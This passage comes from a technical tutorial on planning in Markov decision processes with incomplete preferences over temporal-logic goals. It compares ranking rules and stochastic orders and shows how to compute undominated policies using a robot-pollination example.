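Rahmani and colleagues work through a small example with two facts, a and b, and three goals: φ1 = ◇a, φ2 = ◇b, and φ3 = ¬◇a ∧ ¬◇b, which means that neither ever happens. The user ranks φ1 above φ2 and above φ3, and leaves φ2 and φ3 incomparable. Each formula has a DFA with two states, which record whether a has happened, whether b has happened, and whether anything has happened. Traces can reach four combinations:

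| What has happened | Goals satisfied | MP set |
|---|---|---|
| neither | φ3 | φ3 |
| a only | φ1 | φ1 |
| b only | φ2 | φ2 |
| both | φ1 and φ2 | φ1 |

The next step is to compare the states in pairs. The states "a only" and "both" have the same MP set, so edges run both ways between them and they form one class. Edges lead to that class from "neither" and from "b only", since φ1 is better than φ3 and φ2. No edge connects "neither" with "b only", so there are three classes, one at the top and two incomparable ones below it. If b happens and then a, the run moves from "neither" through "b only" to "both", and only its final state determines its rank.

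The construction turns Bob's four original formulas into an automaton with six states. The table shows the next state after each kind of flower is pollinated. A step without pollination leaves the state unchanged.

| Flowers so far | MP set | After tulips | After daisies | After orchids |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | p4 | tulips only | daisies only | orchids only |
| tulips only | p3 | no change | tulips, then another | tulips, then another |
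| daisies only | p4 | other start, two kinds | no change | other start, two kinds |
| orchids only | p4 | other start, two kinds | other start, two kinds | no change |
| tulips, then another | p1 | no change | no change | no change |
| other start, two kinds | p2 | no change | no change | no change |

Three of the six states belong to the class of p4, so stopping in any of them has the same value. The automaton still has to keep them apart because what the robot can achieve later differs between them. For example, tulips lead from "none" to p3 but from "daisies only" to p2.

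Rahmani and Fu call two preference automata equivalent if they produce the same ranking of traces. They call an automaton canonical if no equivalent one has fewer states. The four-state automaton for a and b is not canonical. Once a has happened, the run stays in the top class whatever follows, so "a only" and "both" can merge into one state. No two states in Bob's automaton can merge.

### Correctness and size

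Rahmani and colleagues prove that the automaton encodes their rule exactly. Two traces are equally good if and only if their final states lie in the same class. One trace is strictly better than another if and only if the preference graph has an edge from the class of the other trace's final state to the class of its own. Otherwise, the traces are incomparable.

The proof first shows that the edges between single states are correct. After the automaton reads w, the component for φ is accepting exactly when w satisfies φ, so the final state has the same MP set as w. Grouping states could still introduce errors if a chain of edges joined two states that the rule does not compare directly. This cannot happen because, by transitivity, whenever a chain leads from one state to another, there is also a direct edge.

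The guarantee holds for any MDP, and the same automaton can be used for any garden with the same three facts. However, it guarantees only that the automaton encodes the rule's ranking exactly, so a user who would reject the rule gets the wrong ranking.

Size is the main computational worry. Duret-Lutz, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Engineering an LTLf Synthesis Tool*, describe a translation whose states record what remains to be satisfied, as a Boolean combination of the formula's subformulas. A formula with k subformulas has at most 2^(2^k) such combinations that differ logically, which bounds the number of states. For n goals with k1, …, kn subformulas, the combined automaton therefore has at most

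2^(2^k1) × … × 2^(2^kn) = 2^(2^k1 + … + 2^kn)

states. The bound is usually far from the truth. The formula ◇a has two subformulas, ◇a and a, so the bound for it is 16, while its automaton has two states. The product with the MDP can be smaller than its bound too: in the garden it contains fewer than 60% of the possible pairs of states.

Duret-Lutz and colleagues point to another problem, which arises even outside the worst case. The number of possible labels doubles with each basic fact, from 8 for Bob's three facts to more than a million for 20. They therefore store the transitions in decision diagrams, which test one fact at a time and share common parts. Spot's *ltlf2dfa* program implements their method. It can also split a formula at its outer "and" and "or" operators, translate the parts separately, and shrink each part's automaton before combining them.

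Comparing the states takes time quadratic in their number. The number of classes depends on the ranking. If the goals are totally ordered, each MP set has one member, so there are at most as many classes as goals. If n goals are mutually incomparable and can occur in any combination, every non-empty set of them is its own MP set, so there are 2ⁿ − 1 classes.

### When achieving more ranks lower

The rule has a serious weakness. With Bob's looser goals T and O, it ranks a run that does only tulips strictly above a run that does both tulips and orchids. The first run has the MP set {T}, and the second has {T, O}. The tulip run is at least as good because its only goal, T, matches the T in the other set. The converse fails because O is not at least as good as T. By the same argument, doing only orchids is also strictly better than doing both.

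A policy computed from this ranking would behave oddly. A robot that had finished the tulips with charge left would avoid the orchids, because pollinating them would lower the rank of its run. It might even take a longer route to do so.

The user can repair this by adding a goal "T and O" and ranking it above both T and O. A run that achieves both then has the MP set {T and O}, which ranks above {T} and {O}. With three incomparable goals, the user has to add the triple as well as the three pairs, and rank it above them. Otherwise, a run that achieves all three goals would satisfy all three pairs, and since the pairs are incomparable with each other, it would rank below a run that achieves just one pair. In general, n incomparable goals need 2ⁿ − n − 1 additional ones, which is 4 for three goals and 1,013 for ten. Adding them all saves nothing over listing exclusive combinations from the start.

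Adding conjunctions makes the list of goals and the preference graph larger. The reachable part of the automaton need not grow, because the states of the automata for T and O already determine whether a run satisfies "T and O". If the user agrees that satisfying more goals is always better, a program could therefore generate the conjunctions automatically, or only those that the MDP allows.

Such gaps are easy to leave. In a drone-delivery example by Kulkarni and colleagues, one drone's preferences rank delivering package 1 above delivering only package 2 or only package 3, and delivering 2 and 3 together above delivering either alone. A schedule that delivers only packages 2 and 3 has a single most-preferred goal, because the list includes that pair as a separate goal. A schedule that delivers all three packages has two most-preferred goals, "package 1" and "packages 2 and 3", which the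 list leaves incomparable. The rule of Rahmani and colleagues therefore ranks it strictly below delivering package 1 alone. Delivering all three may be impossible within the drones' limit of ten time steps, but the gap would matter with a longer limit.

The rule makes sense for some users. If A and B stand for giving a patient two medicines that are dangerous together, a run that achieves only A is better than one that achieves both. The ranking of A and B as single goals is the same in the medical case as in the garden, so no rule based only on this ranking can be right for both.

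### Runs that achieve nothing on the list

A run that satisfies no listed goal has an empty MP set. Under the rule, one run is at least as good as another if every goal in its MP set is at least as good as some goal in the other run's set. An empty set meets this condition vacuously, so a run that satisfies no listed goal is at least as good as every other run. It is strictly better than any run with a non-empty MP set, because the empty set contains no goal for the other run's goals to be at least as good as.

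The "none of these" goal that Rahmani and colleagues add to incomplete lists prevents this. For the drones, Kulkarni and colleagues assume that delivering at least one package is strictly better than delivering none. A "none of these" goal needs careful placement in the ranking. In the example with a and b, φ3 is such a goal and is incomparable with φ2, so a run in which b happens is no better than a run in which nothing does.

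Coverage can fail where nobody expects it. Bob's four original formulas cover every run as long as the robot pollinates one kind of flower at a time. Suppose he plants a mixed bed, where tulips and daisies share a cell and the robot pollinates both at the same instant. If it then does nothing more, its run satisfies none of the four formulas:

- p1 fails because no other kind follows the tulips;
- p2 fails because the daisies do not come before the tulips, and nothing follows them;
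- p3 fails because the robot has also done daisies;
- p4 fails because the robot has done tulips.

With an empty MP set, this run would rank above p1. A program can detect the problem before planning starts by checking whether some trace satisfies none of the goals. Here it would find the mixed bed, and Bob could either rank that outcome or, if his garden has no such bed, exclude the label.

### States that no run can end in

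The formal definition of the combined automaton includes every tuple of component states, even those that no trace reaches. The example with a and b has 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 tuples, but its table lists only four. In one of the other four, the components for φ1 and φ2 record that neither a nor b has happened, while the component for φ3 records that something has. No formula is accepting in that tuple, so it would form its own class above φ1. In another, b has happened but the component for φ3 has not recorded it. Its MP set would be {φ2, φ3}, forming a class below both φ2 and φ3. The remaining two tuples join the top class and cause no problem.

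No run enters these extra classes, but they can affect planning. Some methods of comparing policies set one condition for each class, so an empty class can add a condition. In Bob's case, a tuple in which p2 and p3 both appear satisfied would create a class between them and p4. Building only the tuples that the automaton can reach from its initial state avoids this problem and saves memory.

The initial state may need the same treatment. The automata that Spot produces never accept the empty trace. If they are converted to automata with accepting states and then combined, the initial state satisfies no goal, not even "none of these", and becomes a spurious best class. Every run of an MDP has at least the label of its starting state, so the automaton always reads something before a run ends. The ranking should therefore leave out the initial state, although the automaton still needs it as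 a starting point.

### A rule that allows cycles

Kulkarni and Fu (2022), in *Opportunistic Qualitative Planning in Stochastic Systems with Incomplete Preferences over Reachability Objectives*, use the same MP sets with a different rule, as a basis for strategies that improve on the outcome already within reach. Under their rule, one run is strictly better than another if

- some goal in its MP set is strictly better than some goal in the other's, and
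- no goal in the other's MP set is strictly better than any goal in its own.

Runs with identical MP sets are equally good, and all other pairs are incomparable. This avoids the odd result for tulips and orchids, because neither {T} nor {T, O} is a strict improvement on the other, so the runs are incomparable. The robot no longer has a reason to avoid the orchids, but it has no reason to pollinate them either. An empty MP set is incomparable with every other set. This is better than ranking it first, but it still means that no run ranks above one that fails completely.

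The rule has a different defect, which appears with six goals. Suppose the user ranks A above B, C above D and E above F, and compares nothing else. Consider three runs that satisfy exactly {A, F}, {B, C} and {D, E}:

- {A, F} is better than {B, C}, because A is better than B and neither B nor C is better than A or F;
- {B, C} is better than {D, E}, because C is better than D and neither D nor E is better than B or C;
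- {D, E} is better than {A, F}, because E is better than F and neither A nor F is better than D or E.

Each run is strictly worse than one of the others, so none of the three is a best choice. Kulkarni and Fu define a preference as a reflexive and transitive relation, but their rule does not produce one here. The construction with strongly connected components would hide this problem, because the edges would form a cycle that puts all three runs in one preference class, and the planner would treat them as equally good. Under the rule of Rahmani and colleagues, the three runs are incomparable. For example, {A, F} is not at least as good as {B, C}, since F matches neither B nor C.

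### What theory says about ranking sets

Economists have studied how to extend a ranking of objects to a ranking of sets of those objects, and found that some reasonable demands conflict. One, dominance, requires that adding an object better than everything in a set improves the set, and that adding one worse than everything in it makes the set worse. Another, independence, requires that if one set is better than another, adding the same new object to both does not reverse their order. In *A Note on the Extension of an Order on a Set to the Power Set*, Kannai and Peleg (1984) proved that when six or more objects are ranked without ties, no complete and transitive ranking of the non-empty sets meets both demands.

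Barberà and Pattanaik (1984), in *Extending an Order on a Set to the Power Set*, showed that three objects are enough for dominance to conflict with the requirement that adding the same object to two sets preserves strict preference between them. Let x be better than y, and y better than z. By dominance, {x} is better than {x, y}, so adding z to both makes {x, z} better than {x, y, z}. Also by dominance, {y, z} is better than {z}, so adding x to both makes {x, y, z} better than {x, z}, which is a contradiction.

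These theorems do not rule out a sensible ranking of runs, because they concern sets of alternatives, only one of which will occur. Adding a worse prize to a set of possible prizes makes the set less attractive. But a run achieves all of its goals together, and achieving a worse goal y in addition to x is usually no loss. When the goals can be ordered from best to worst, the rule of Rahmani and colleagues compares runs by their best goal alone. It therefore ranks {x} and {x, y} as equally good, which violates dominance and so avoids the contradiction.

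With incomparable goals, their rule also violates independence. Suppose Bob adds a goal D, to do the daisies at some point, which he ranks below O and leaves incomparable with T. Doing only tulips is still better than doing tulips and orchids. But if both runs also include daisies, the order reverses, because the MP sets become {T, D} and {T, O}, and O is better than D. Whether orchids help or hurt depends on whether the robot also does the daisies, though nothing in Bob's ranking implies this.

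Exchanging the roles of the two runs in the condition gives another rule:

w1 is at least as good as w2 if, for every φ′ in MP(w2), there is some φ in MP(w1) such that φ is at least as good as φ′.

Now w1 must achieve a goal that matches or beats each goal w2 achieves. Doing both tulips and orchids is better than doing either alone, and a run that achieves no listed goal ranks last. The relation is transitive, and it satisfies independence because a goal added to both runs matches itself. Only the comparison edges in the automaton change.

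In the theory of nondeterministic programs, the rule of Rahmani and colleagues is known as the Smyth order, and the exchanged version as the Hoare order. The Smyth order suits a set of possible results, where a smaller set means less uncertainty. The Hoare order is more natural for goals that a run achieves together. It assumes that achieving more never hurts, so in the case of the two medicines the user would have to write "A without B" and "B without A" and rank "both" separately.

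| Comparison | Rahmani and colleagues | Kulkarni and Fu | Exchanged condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| One most-preferred goal in each run | as the goals are ranked | as the goals are ranked | as the goals are ranked |
| T alone against T and O | T alone is better | incomparable | T and O is better |
| No listed goal against the best goal | no listed goal is better | incomparable | the best goal is better |
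| Cycles | impossible | possible | impossible |

If the goals are mutually exclusive and cover every run, the choice of rule makes no difference, which is a good reason to write a short list that way. If the goals overlap, the user should find out which rule a tool applies. Rahmani and colleagues offer an online tool that turns ranked formulas into a preference automaton, and Bob's looser goals can be used to test it or any other tool. The user can enter T and O as incomparable, with N below both, and look up the class of runs that satisfy both T and O. If that class ranks below the class of runs that satisfy only T, the user needs to list separately every combination of incomparable goals that they value.

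## Deciding when one policy is better than another

Every finished run ends in exactly one preference class, so each policy yields a list of probabilities, one per class, that add up to 1. The rule the designer chooses for comparing these lists affects which policies a planner may return.

### Three stochastic orders

Rahmani and colleagues use three rules that William Massey introduced in 1987. Each is a stochastic order, which ranks distributions by comparing the probabilities they give to chosen sets of outcomes. All of the chosen sets are increasing: if such a set contains an outcome, it also contains every outcome at least as good. An increasing set works like a pass mark, and its probability is the chance of passing. The orders differ in which marks they use:

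- The strong order compares every increasing set.
- The weak order compares, for each outcome x, the set of outcomes at least as good as x.
- The weak* order compares, for each outcome x, the set that remains after removing x and everything worse than x.

The empty set and the set of all outcomes don't affect the comparison, since their probabilities are always 0 and 1. One distribution dominates another if it gives every compared set at least as high a probability, and gives at least one of them a higher probability. A policy is undominated if no other policy dominates it.

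Bob's ranking has four increasing sets that matter. The table gives their probabilities under the three policies for the miniature garden. Policy A lands at the tulips, B flies on to the daisies, and C visits the daisies and then the orchids.

| Increasing set | Meaning | Orders that compare it | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| {p1} | the best outcome | strong, weak | 0 | 0.45 | 0 |
| {p1, p2} | p2 or better | all three | 0 | 0.45 | 0.90 |
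| {p1, p3} | p3 or better | all three | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0 |
| {p1, p2, p3} | anything but p4 | strong, weak* | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.90 |

The weak order compares policies by their probability of reaching a given outcome or something better, and the weak* order compares them by their probability of avoiding a given outcome and everything below it. Of these two, only the weak order includes Bob's chance of p1 on its own, and only the weak* order includes his chance of avoiding p4. The strong order includes both, which makes dominance harder to achieve.

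B dominates A under all three orders. B and C are incomparable under all three, because C is more likely to reach p2 or better and B is more likely to reach p3 or better. From Bob's ranking, we can therefore rule out A but cannot choose between B and C.

Moving 0.45 of probability from p3 up to p1 turns A's distribution into B's. In *Stochastic Inequalities on Partially Ordered Spaces*, Kamae, Krengel and O'Brien use a result of Strassen to show that dominance in the strong order always has this form, meaning that the outcomes of the two distributions can be paired so that the dominating distribution's outcome is at least as good in every pair. For finitely many outcomes, Mosler and Scarsini (1991) describe the corresponding test in *Some Theory of Stochastic Dominance*, which checks whether one distribution can be turned into the other by moving probability only to outcomes that are at least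 as good.

The pairing is only a mathematical device, so the dominating policy can still do worse on a particular run. In *Fixing Stochastic Dominance*, Russell describes two gambles on a single card. One wins a scooter if the card is red, and the other wins a scooter if it is a club. The gamble on red dominates because its chance of winning is one half rather than one quarter, but if the card is a club, only the other gamble wins.

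### Total rankings

The three orders coincide when the ranking is total. Let x1, x2, …, xn be the outcomes from best to worst. The only increasing sets are then the top k outcomes, for each k. The outcomes at least as good as xk are the top k, and removing xk and everything worse leaves the top k − 1. All three orders therefore compare the same n − 1 sets. Economists call the resulting relation first-order stochastic dominance. One distribution dominates another if, for every k, it is at least as likely to produce xk or better, and for some k it is more likely.

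First-order dominance does not depend on how much better one outcome is than the next. To see why, suppose a user has a utility function u that respects the ranking, so that a better outcome never has a lower number. The expected utility of a policy is then

u(xn) + the sum, for k from 1 to n − 1, of (u(xk) − u(xk+1)) × Pr(top k outcomes).

One policy is at least as likely as another to reach each threshold exactly when its expected utility is at least as high under every utility function that respects the ranking. If it has at least as high a probability for every top-k set, its expected utility is at least as high because none of the differences in utility is negative. If it has a lower probability for some top-k set, its expected utility is lower under the utility function that assigns 1 to those k outcomes and 0 to the rest.

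The same reasoning works for a partial order, because the outcomes whose utility reaches a given level form an increasing set whenever the utility function respects the ranking. A policy that dominates another under the strong order therefore also has at least as high an expected utility under every such function.

Even a total ranking leaves some policies incomparable. If Bob decided that p2 was better than p3, B would still have the higher chance of p1, but C would still have the higher chance of p2 or better.

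The three orders are guaranteed to coincide here because an automaton has only finitely many classes. Russell, by contrast, imagines an afterlife with uncountably many circles of Hell and Heaven, ranked in a single order from worst to best. One choice is certain to lead to Hell and another to Heaven, yet for every circle, both choices have the same probability of leading to that circle or a better one. The weak order would therefore rate the two choices as equally good.

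### Where the orders disagree

With a partial order, two of the rules can give opposite answers. In an example by Rahmani and colleagues, outcome a is better than b and c, both are better than d, and b and c are incomparable. Bob's ranking has the same structure. The distribution P2 assigns probability 0.5 to b, 0.3 to c and 0.2 to d. The distribution P3 assigns 0.3 to a, 0.2 to b and 0.5 to d.

| Increasing set | Orders that compare it | P2 | P3 |
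|---|---|---|---|
| {a} | strong, weak | 0 | 0.3 |
| {a, b} | all three | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| {a, c} | all three | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| {a, b, c} | strong, weak* | 0.8 | 0.5 |

The weak order ranks P3 above P2 because P3 has the better chance of a. The weak* order ranks P2 above P3 because P2 has the better chance of avoiding d. Under the strong order they are incomparable. (In their calculation for the strong order, Rahmani and colleagues print 1 instead of 0.8 for P2's probability of {a, b, c}, but this does not change the result.)

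Changing P2 into P3 means moving 0.3 of probability up from b to a and 0.3 down from c to d. For a user with utilities, the change in expected utility is

0.3 × (u(a) − u(b)) − 0.3 × (u(c) − u(d)).

P3 is better than P2 if the step from b up to a is worth more than the step from d up to c, and worse if it is worth less. A ranking like Bob's does not determine which step is worth more. Using the weak order amounts to assuming that the step from b to a is worth at least as much as the step from d to c, and using the weak* order amounts to assuming that it is worth at most as much.

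This holds for every pair of distributions over these four outcomes. Mosler and Scarsini show that comparing the probabilities of a family of sets is equivalent to comparing expected utility for every function that is a sum of positive multiples of the sets' indicator functions (1 inside the set, 0 outside). All increasing sets together generate every utility function that respects the ranking. In the four-outcome example, the sets of the weak order generate only those with u(a) + u(d) ≥ u(b) + u(c), and the sets of the weak* order generate only those with u(a) + u(d) ≤ u(b) + u(c). A person with utilities of the second kind would rather have an even chance of b or c than an even chance of a or d. If a means getting two good things, b and c each mean getting a different one of them, and d means getting neither, Mosler and Scarsini call this attitude multivariate risk aversion.

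Russell argues that the weak order is wrong when outcomes are incomparable. In his example, Inga wants to write in a café with good coffee and a calm atmosphere. She prefers having both to having only one, and cannot rank the coffee against the atmosphere. The Percolator offers both with probability 2/3, but with probability 1/3 it is closed and she loses most of her writing day. Quixote's offers both, only the coffee, or only the atmosphere, each with probability 1/3. The weak order puts the Percolator first, although it is the worse choice if a lost day is bad enough. Russell instead compares all increasing sets, as the strong order does, which leaves the two cafés incomparable.

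The weak* order fails in the opposite case, because it ranks Quixote's first even for someone who needs both coffee and calm to write and for whom having only one is hardly better than a closed door.

Russell's objection matters less if the order is only used to filter out policies. With finitely many classes, the probabilities of the sets in the weak order determine the whole distribution, which can be recovered by subtraction, starting from the best classes. The same is true of the weak* order, starting from the worst. A policy that dominates another under the strong order therefore also dominates it under the other two, so any policy that is undominated under the weak or weak* order is also undominated under the strong order. The two weaker orders may exclude a policy that would suit the user's actual values. A designer who knows that avoiding the worst outcome matters most has a reason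 to use weak*, but without such knowledge the strong order is safer.

### How much an incomplete ranking can rule out

The strong order can require many more comparisons than the weak and weak* orders. For Bob's ranking, the weak and weak* orders compare three sets each and the strong order compares four. With ten mutually incomparable outcomes, the weak order compares 10 sets, each containing a single outcome, and the weak* order also compares 10. The strong order compares 2¹⁰ − 2 = 1,022 sets, which is every subset except the empty set and the full one, because every subset is increasing when no outcome has a better one that the subset would have to include. Most of these comparisons are redundant here, since the ten single-outcome probabilities determine all the others by addition. For rankings like Bob's, however, the extra set matters, as P2 and P3 show.

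A more serious problem is that no policy can dominate another if all classes are incomparable. Under the weak order, a dominating policy would have to give every class at least as much probability as the other policy does, and some class more, so its probabilities would add up to more than 1. The weak* order compares the chances of avoiding each class, so a dominating policy's probabilities would add up to less than 1. Under the strong order, a gain on any set is a loss on its complement, which the order also compares.

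Every policy is then undominated, so the guarantee rules out none of them. If Bob withdrew all his comparisons between p1, p2, p3 and p4, a policy that kept the robot in its starting cell until the battery ran out would be undominated, even though it always ends in p4. A planner that returned this policy would still satisfy the guarantee.

Adding a few comparisons helps only a little. If Bob says only that he ranks p4 below the other three, any policy that sometimes avoids p4 dominates staying put. But every policy that is certain to avoid p4 is undominated, including one that always achieves p3, even if the robot could always have achieved p1. Before relying on the guarantee, a user can check whether the ranking rules out a few obviously poor policies, such as doing nothing.

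### Rules that rank more policies

Deciding between B and C requires information that Bob's ranking lacks, and an expected score adds it in the form of numbers. *Probabilistic Planning with Prioritized Preferences over Temporal Logic Objectives* gives each trace a dissatisfaction score and looks for the policy with the lowest expected score. This makes any two policies comparable, but as with rewards for Bob's goals, the result depends on how far apart the outcomes' scores are. If a scores 10, d scores 0, and b and c both score w, the choice between P3 and P2 changes at w = 5.

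If every better outcome has a strictly better score, the policy with the best expected score is undominated under the strong order. A score can therefore be used to choose one of the undominated policies. But it may conflict with the weaker orders. At w = 6, for example, P2 has a higher expected score than P3, although P3 dominates P2 under the weak order.

A lexicographic rule doesn't need numerical values for the outcomes. It compares policies by their probability of reaching the best outcome and considers the next-best outcome only if they tie. Under this rule, B beats C because B reaches p1 with probability 0.45 and C never does. The rule assumes that any gain in the chance of p1 outweighs any loss among lower-ranked outcomes, so a policy with a 1% chance of p1 that otherwise ended in p4 would beat one that always reached p2. Bob would also have to rank p2 and p3 in case two policies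 tied on p1.

Another approach compares policies by their worst possible outcomes. A, B and C can all end in p4, so this rule ranks them equally. It suits a user who cannot accept even one bad run, or who does not trust the probabilities, but it ignores how likely each outcome is. *Non-dominated almost-sure winning*, a solution concept from *Sequential Decision Making in Stochastic Games with Incomplete Preferences over Temporal Objectives*, is similarly based on what a player can secure with probability one, whatever the opponent does.

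### Fu's value of preference satisfaction

An earlier proposal accepts incomplete rankings and still gives every policy a number. Fu (2021), in *Probabilistic Planning with Preferences over Temporal Goals*, defines the "value of preference satisfaction" for a fixed number of steps, T. For a single comparison, "x is better than y", the value is

Pr(x) if Pr(x) ≥ Pr(y), and 0 otherwise,

where Pr(x) is the probability that the run satisfies x when time is up. The user can join comparisons with "and", which takes the smallest of their values, or with "or", which takes the largest. There is also a definition for longer chains of outcomes, but the planning method handles only single comparisons and their combinations.

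The method writes the problem as a mixed-integer linear program, in which only some variables must be whole numbers. For each time step, state of the product MDP and action, a continuous variable gives the probability of being in that state and taking that action. For each comparison, a variable that is either 0 or 1 records whether the better outcome is likely enough to count. Solving such programs is NP-hard in general, and the number of variables grows with T. The resulting policy may choose different actions in the same state depending on how much time is left.

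Fu tested the method on a 5-by-5 grid with three regions to visit and obstacles that trap the robot permanently. For the preference "all three regions rather than either of two particular pairs", the value was zero with up to 10 steps, because the robot could not visit all three regions in that time. The value was positive from 11 steps and rose as the limit increased. Fu then used "or" to add the preference "either of those pairs rather than a single region". At every time limit from 6 to 24 steps, the best policy satisfied only the added preference, and the original preference had a value of zero. The robot scored more by aiming for the less preferred goal because it was easier to reach. The longest computation took 28 seconds.

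Joining comparisons with "and" can also give a worse policy a higher value. Suppose Bob joins all four of his comparisons: p1 over p2, p1 over p3, p2 over p4 and p3 over p4. A policy that is certain to end in p1 has value 0, because the value of "p2 over p4" is the probability of p2, which is 0. A policy that ends in p1 with probability 0.4 and in each of the others with probability 0.2 has value 0.2, so the planner would choose it over the policy that is certain to end in p1.

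A single comparison is enough to cause trouble. Let Bob enter only "p1 over p3", and consider two policies that never end in p2:

| Policy | p1 | p3 | p4 | Fu's value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| D | 0.40 | 0.45 | 0.15 | 0 |
| E | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.30 |

D is more likely than E to reach p1 and much less likely to end in p4, and it dominates E under all three stochastic orders for Bob's full ranking. But D's value is 0 because it ends in p3 slightly more often than in p1.

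## Computing a policy for a partial order of goals

A stochastic order can compare two given policies, but finding an undominated policy by comparing pairs is impractical. In the garden, the robot has up to five actions in each of tens of thousands of product states, so there are far too many policies to list, even counting only the deterministic memoryless ones. Rahmani and colleagues instead turn the task into a multi-objective MDP, an MDP with several quantities to maximise at once, which existing methods can solve.

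### One objective for each compared set

The product of the garden MDP and Bob's preference automaton has six end states, one for each automaton state. Each set of outcomes that a stochastic order compares corresponds to a set of end states, and the probability of reaching one of those states becomes an objective.

| Objective | Final automaton states that count | Orders that use it |
|---|---|---|
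| {p1} | "tulips, then another" | weak, strong |
| {p1, p2} | "tulips, then another" and "other start, two kinds" | all three |
| {p1, p3} | "tulips, then another" and "tulips only" | all three |
| {p1, p2, p3} | all of the states above | strong, weak* |

A run that ends in p1 counts towards every objective, and one that ends in p4 counts towards none. Each policy has one value for each objective. Under the weak order, policy B from the miniature garden has the values (0.45, 0.45, 0.75) and policy C has (0, 0.90, 0). A policy is Pareto optimal if no other policy has at least as high a value on every objective and a higher value on at least one.

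Two objectives, {p1, p2} and {p1, p3}, would be enough to encode Bob's ranking of outcomes, since p1 counts towards both, p2 and p3 towards one each, and p4 towards neither. However, they can't tell some policies apart. An even chance of p1 or p4 and an even chance of p2 or p3 both score one half on each objective. The weak order separates these two policies by adding the objective {p1}, and the weak* order by adding {p1, p2, p3}.

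### Why a Pareto optimal policy is undominated

Let μ be a policy on the product, and let π be the policy in the original MDP that tracks the automaton state and follows μ's choices. Rahmani and colleagues prove that if μ is Pareto optimal for the objectives of a stochastic order, then no policy dominates π under that order.

The proof starts from the fact that a run under μ stops in the end state (end, q) exactly when the trace of the corresponding run under π takes the automaton to q. So the probability that μ reaches an objective's end states equals the probability that π produces a trace in the matching preference classes.

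For each of the infinitely many ranked traces w, the weak order uses the set of all traces at least as good as w. But traces in the same class share the same set, so there are at most as many different sets as classes. Each set is either an objective or the set of all traces, which always has probability 1.

Suppose that some policy π′ dominates π. Then π′ is at least as likely as π to end in each compared set, and more likely to end in at least one. A memoryless policy on the product can match these probabilities, even if π′ depends on the whole history. That product policy would have better values than μ, which contradicts the Pareto optimality of μ. The same argument applies to the strong and weak* orders, with different compared sets.

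The argument assumes that every run ends with probability one. It also needs randomised policies, because the matching product policy may have to randomise. Finally, every class must contain at least one trace. The spurious class where p2 and p3 both appear satisfied contains none, and including it would add {p1, p2, p3} to the objectives of the weak order. A policy could then be Pareto optimal because of its value on that objective, even though another policy dominates it under the true weak order.

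In the 2022 version of their work, Rahmani and colleagues also state the converse for the weak order, that every undominated policy is Pareto optimal. The same reasoning works for the other two orders, so considering only Pareto optimal values excludes no undominated distribution.

### A linear program over expected visits

Linear programming maximises a linear expression subject to linear constraints. The probability of reaching an outcome is not linear in a policy's action probabilities, because it involves products of them, so the program usually uses expected visit counts as its variables instead.

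For each product state x that is not an end state, and each action a available there, let y(x, a) be the expected number of times that a run takes action a in state x. These numbers are finite because every policy ends its runs. They must be non-negative and satisfy one flow constraint for each state x:

sum over a of y(x, a) = start(x) + sum over x′ and a′ of y(x′, a′) × T(x′, a′, x).

Here start(x) is 1 for the starting state and 0 for every other state, and T gives the transition probabilities of the product. The left side counts departures from x and the right side counts arrivals. The value of objective i is

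V_i = sum over x and a of y(x, a) × T(x, a, Z_i),

where Z_i is the objective's set of end states and T(x, a, Z_i) is the probability that action a leads from x directly into that set. Since a run enters an end state only once, the expected number of entries equals the probability of entering. The program then maximises w_1V_1 + … + w_NV_N for chosen weights w_1, …, w_N.

The solution gives a randomised policy, which takes action a in state x with probability

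μ(x, a) = y(x, a) / (sum over b of y(x, b)).

If the denominator is 0, the policy never visits x, so any action works there. The recovered policy has exactly the visit counts used to compute it, because the flow constraints have only one solution once the action probabilities are fixed, and the policy's true visit counts satisfy them. Memory adds nothing here, because applying the same formula to the visit counts of a policy with memory gives a memoryless policy with the same counts and therefore the same values. Rahmani and colleagues take this fact from Chatterjee, Majumdar and Henzinger (2006).

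The miniature garden is small enough to solve by hand. Add policy C's route as a second action at the start, and suppose that it leads directly to p2 with probability 0.9 and to p4 with probability 0.1. Let f and c be the expected numbers of times that the robot sets off for the tulips and for the daisies. Let l and g be the expected numbers of times that it lands at the tulips and flies on from them. The flow constraints are:

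- at the start: f + c = 1 + 0.2f;
- at the tulips: l + g = 0.6f.

The probability of p1 is 0.6g, that of p2 is 0.9c, and that of p3 is l + 0.4g. Suppose Bob wants a chance of at least 0.3 that the robot starts with tulips, which means p1 or p3. Subject to that, he wants the best chance of p1 or p2. The program becomes:

maximise 0.6g + 0.9c, subject to the flow constraints and l + g ≥ 0.3.

The solution is f = 0.5, c = 0.6, l = 0 and g = 0.3, which gives a probability of 0.72 for p1 or p2. At the start, the recovered policy heads for the tulips with probability 0.5/1.1, or about 0.45. Only 40% of runs take the tulip route, because whenever the wind keeps the robot at the start, it chooses again and may pick the daisies.

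A program that maximises one objective subject to thresholds on the others can return a dominated policy if several policies tie on that objective. Maximising the sum of all the objectives, subject to the same thresholds, avoids this because any policy that dominated the result would also meet the thresholds and have a larger sum.

For the full garden, the program has fewer than 36,649 flow constraints. With at most five actions per state, it has fewer than 183,245 variables. Most coefficients are zero because each action leads to only a few states.

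### Weighted sums and value iteration

Without thresholds, a simpler method is enough. Give each end state a score equal to the total weight of the objectives to which it counts. The best expected score V(x) from any other state then satisfies

V(x) = max over a of the sum over x′ of T(x, a, x′) × V(x′).

Value iteration starts with V(x) = 0 for these states and repeatedly replaces each value with the right-hand side, until no value changes by more than a small tolerance. If every action uses some charge, a single pass through the states in order of increasing charge is enough, starting with an empty battery. The policy takes one maximising action in each state, so it is deterministic. Rahmani and colleagues use this equation to solve the garden example.

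If all weights are strictly positive, the resulting policy is Pareto optimal. A policy that dominated it would be at least as good on every objective and better on at least one, so it would have a higher weighted sum. This is impossible because the resulting policy maximises that sum.

The argument fails if some weights are zero. Suppose that in the miniature garden {p1, p3} has weight 1 and the other objectives have weight 0. Policies A and B both reach p1 or p3 with probability 0.75, so the solver may return A, although B dominates it. Rahmani and colleagues' definition allows zero weights, but random sampling almost never produces one. Very small weights can cause the same problem in practice. If {p1} has a weight of one billionth, B's advantage over A could be smaller than the tolerance at which value iteration stops.

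The weights are easier to interpret as scores for outcomes. Under the weak order, with weights that add up to 1, p1 always scores 1 and p4 scores 0. The score of p2 is the weight on {p1, p2}, and the score of p3 is the weight on {p1, p3}. Choosing the weights therefore determines where p2 and p3 fall on the scale between p4 and p1.

### Results for the garden

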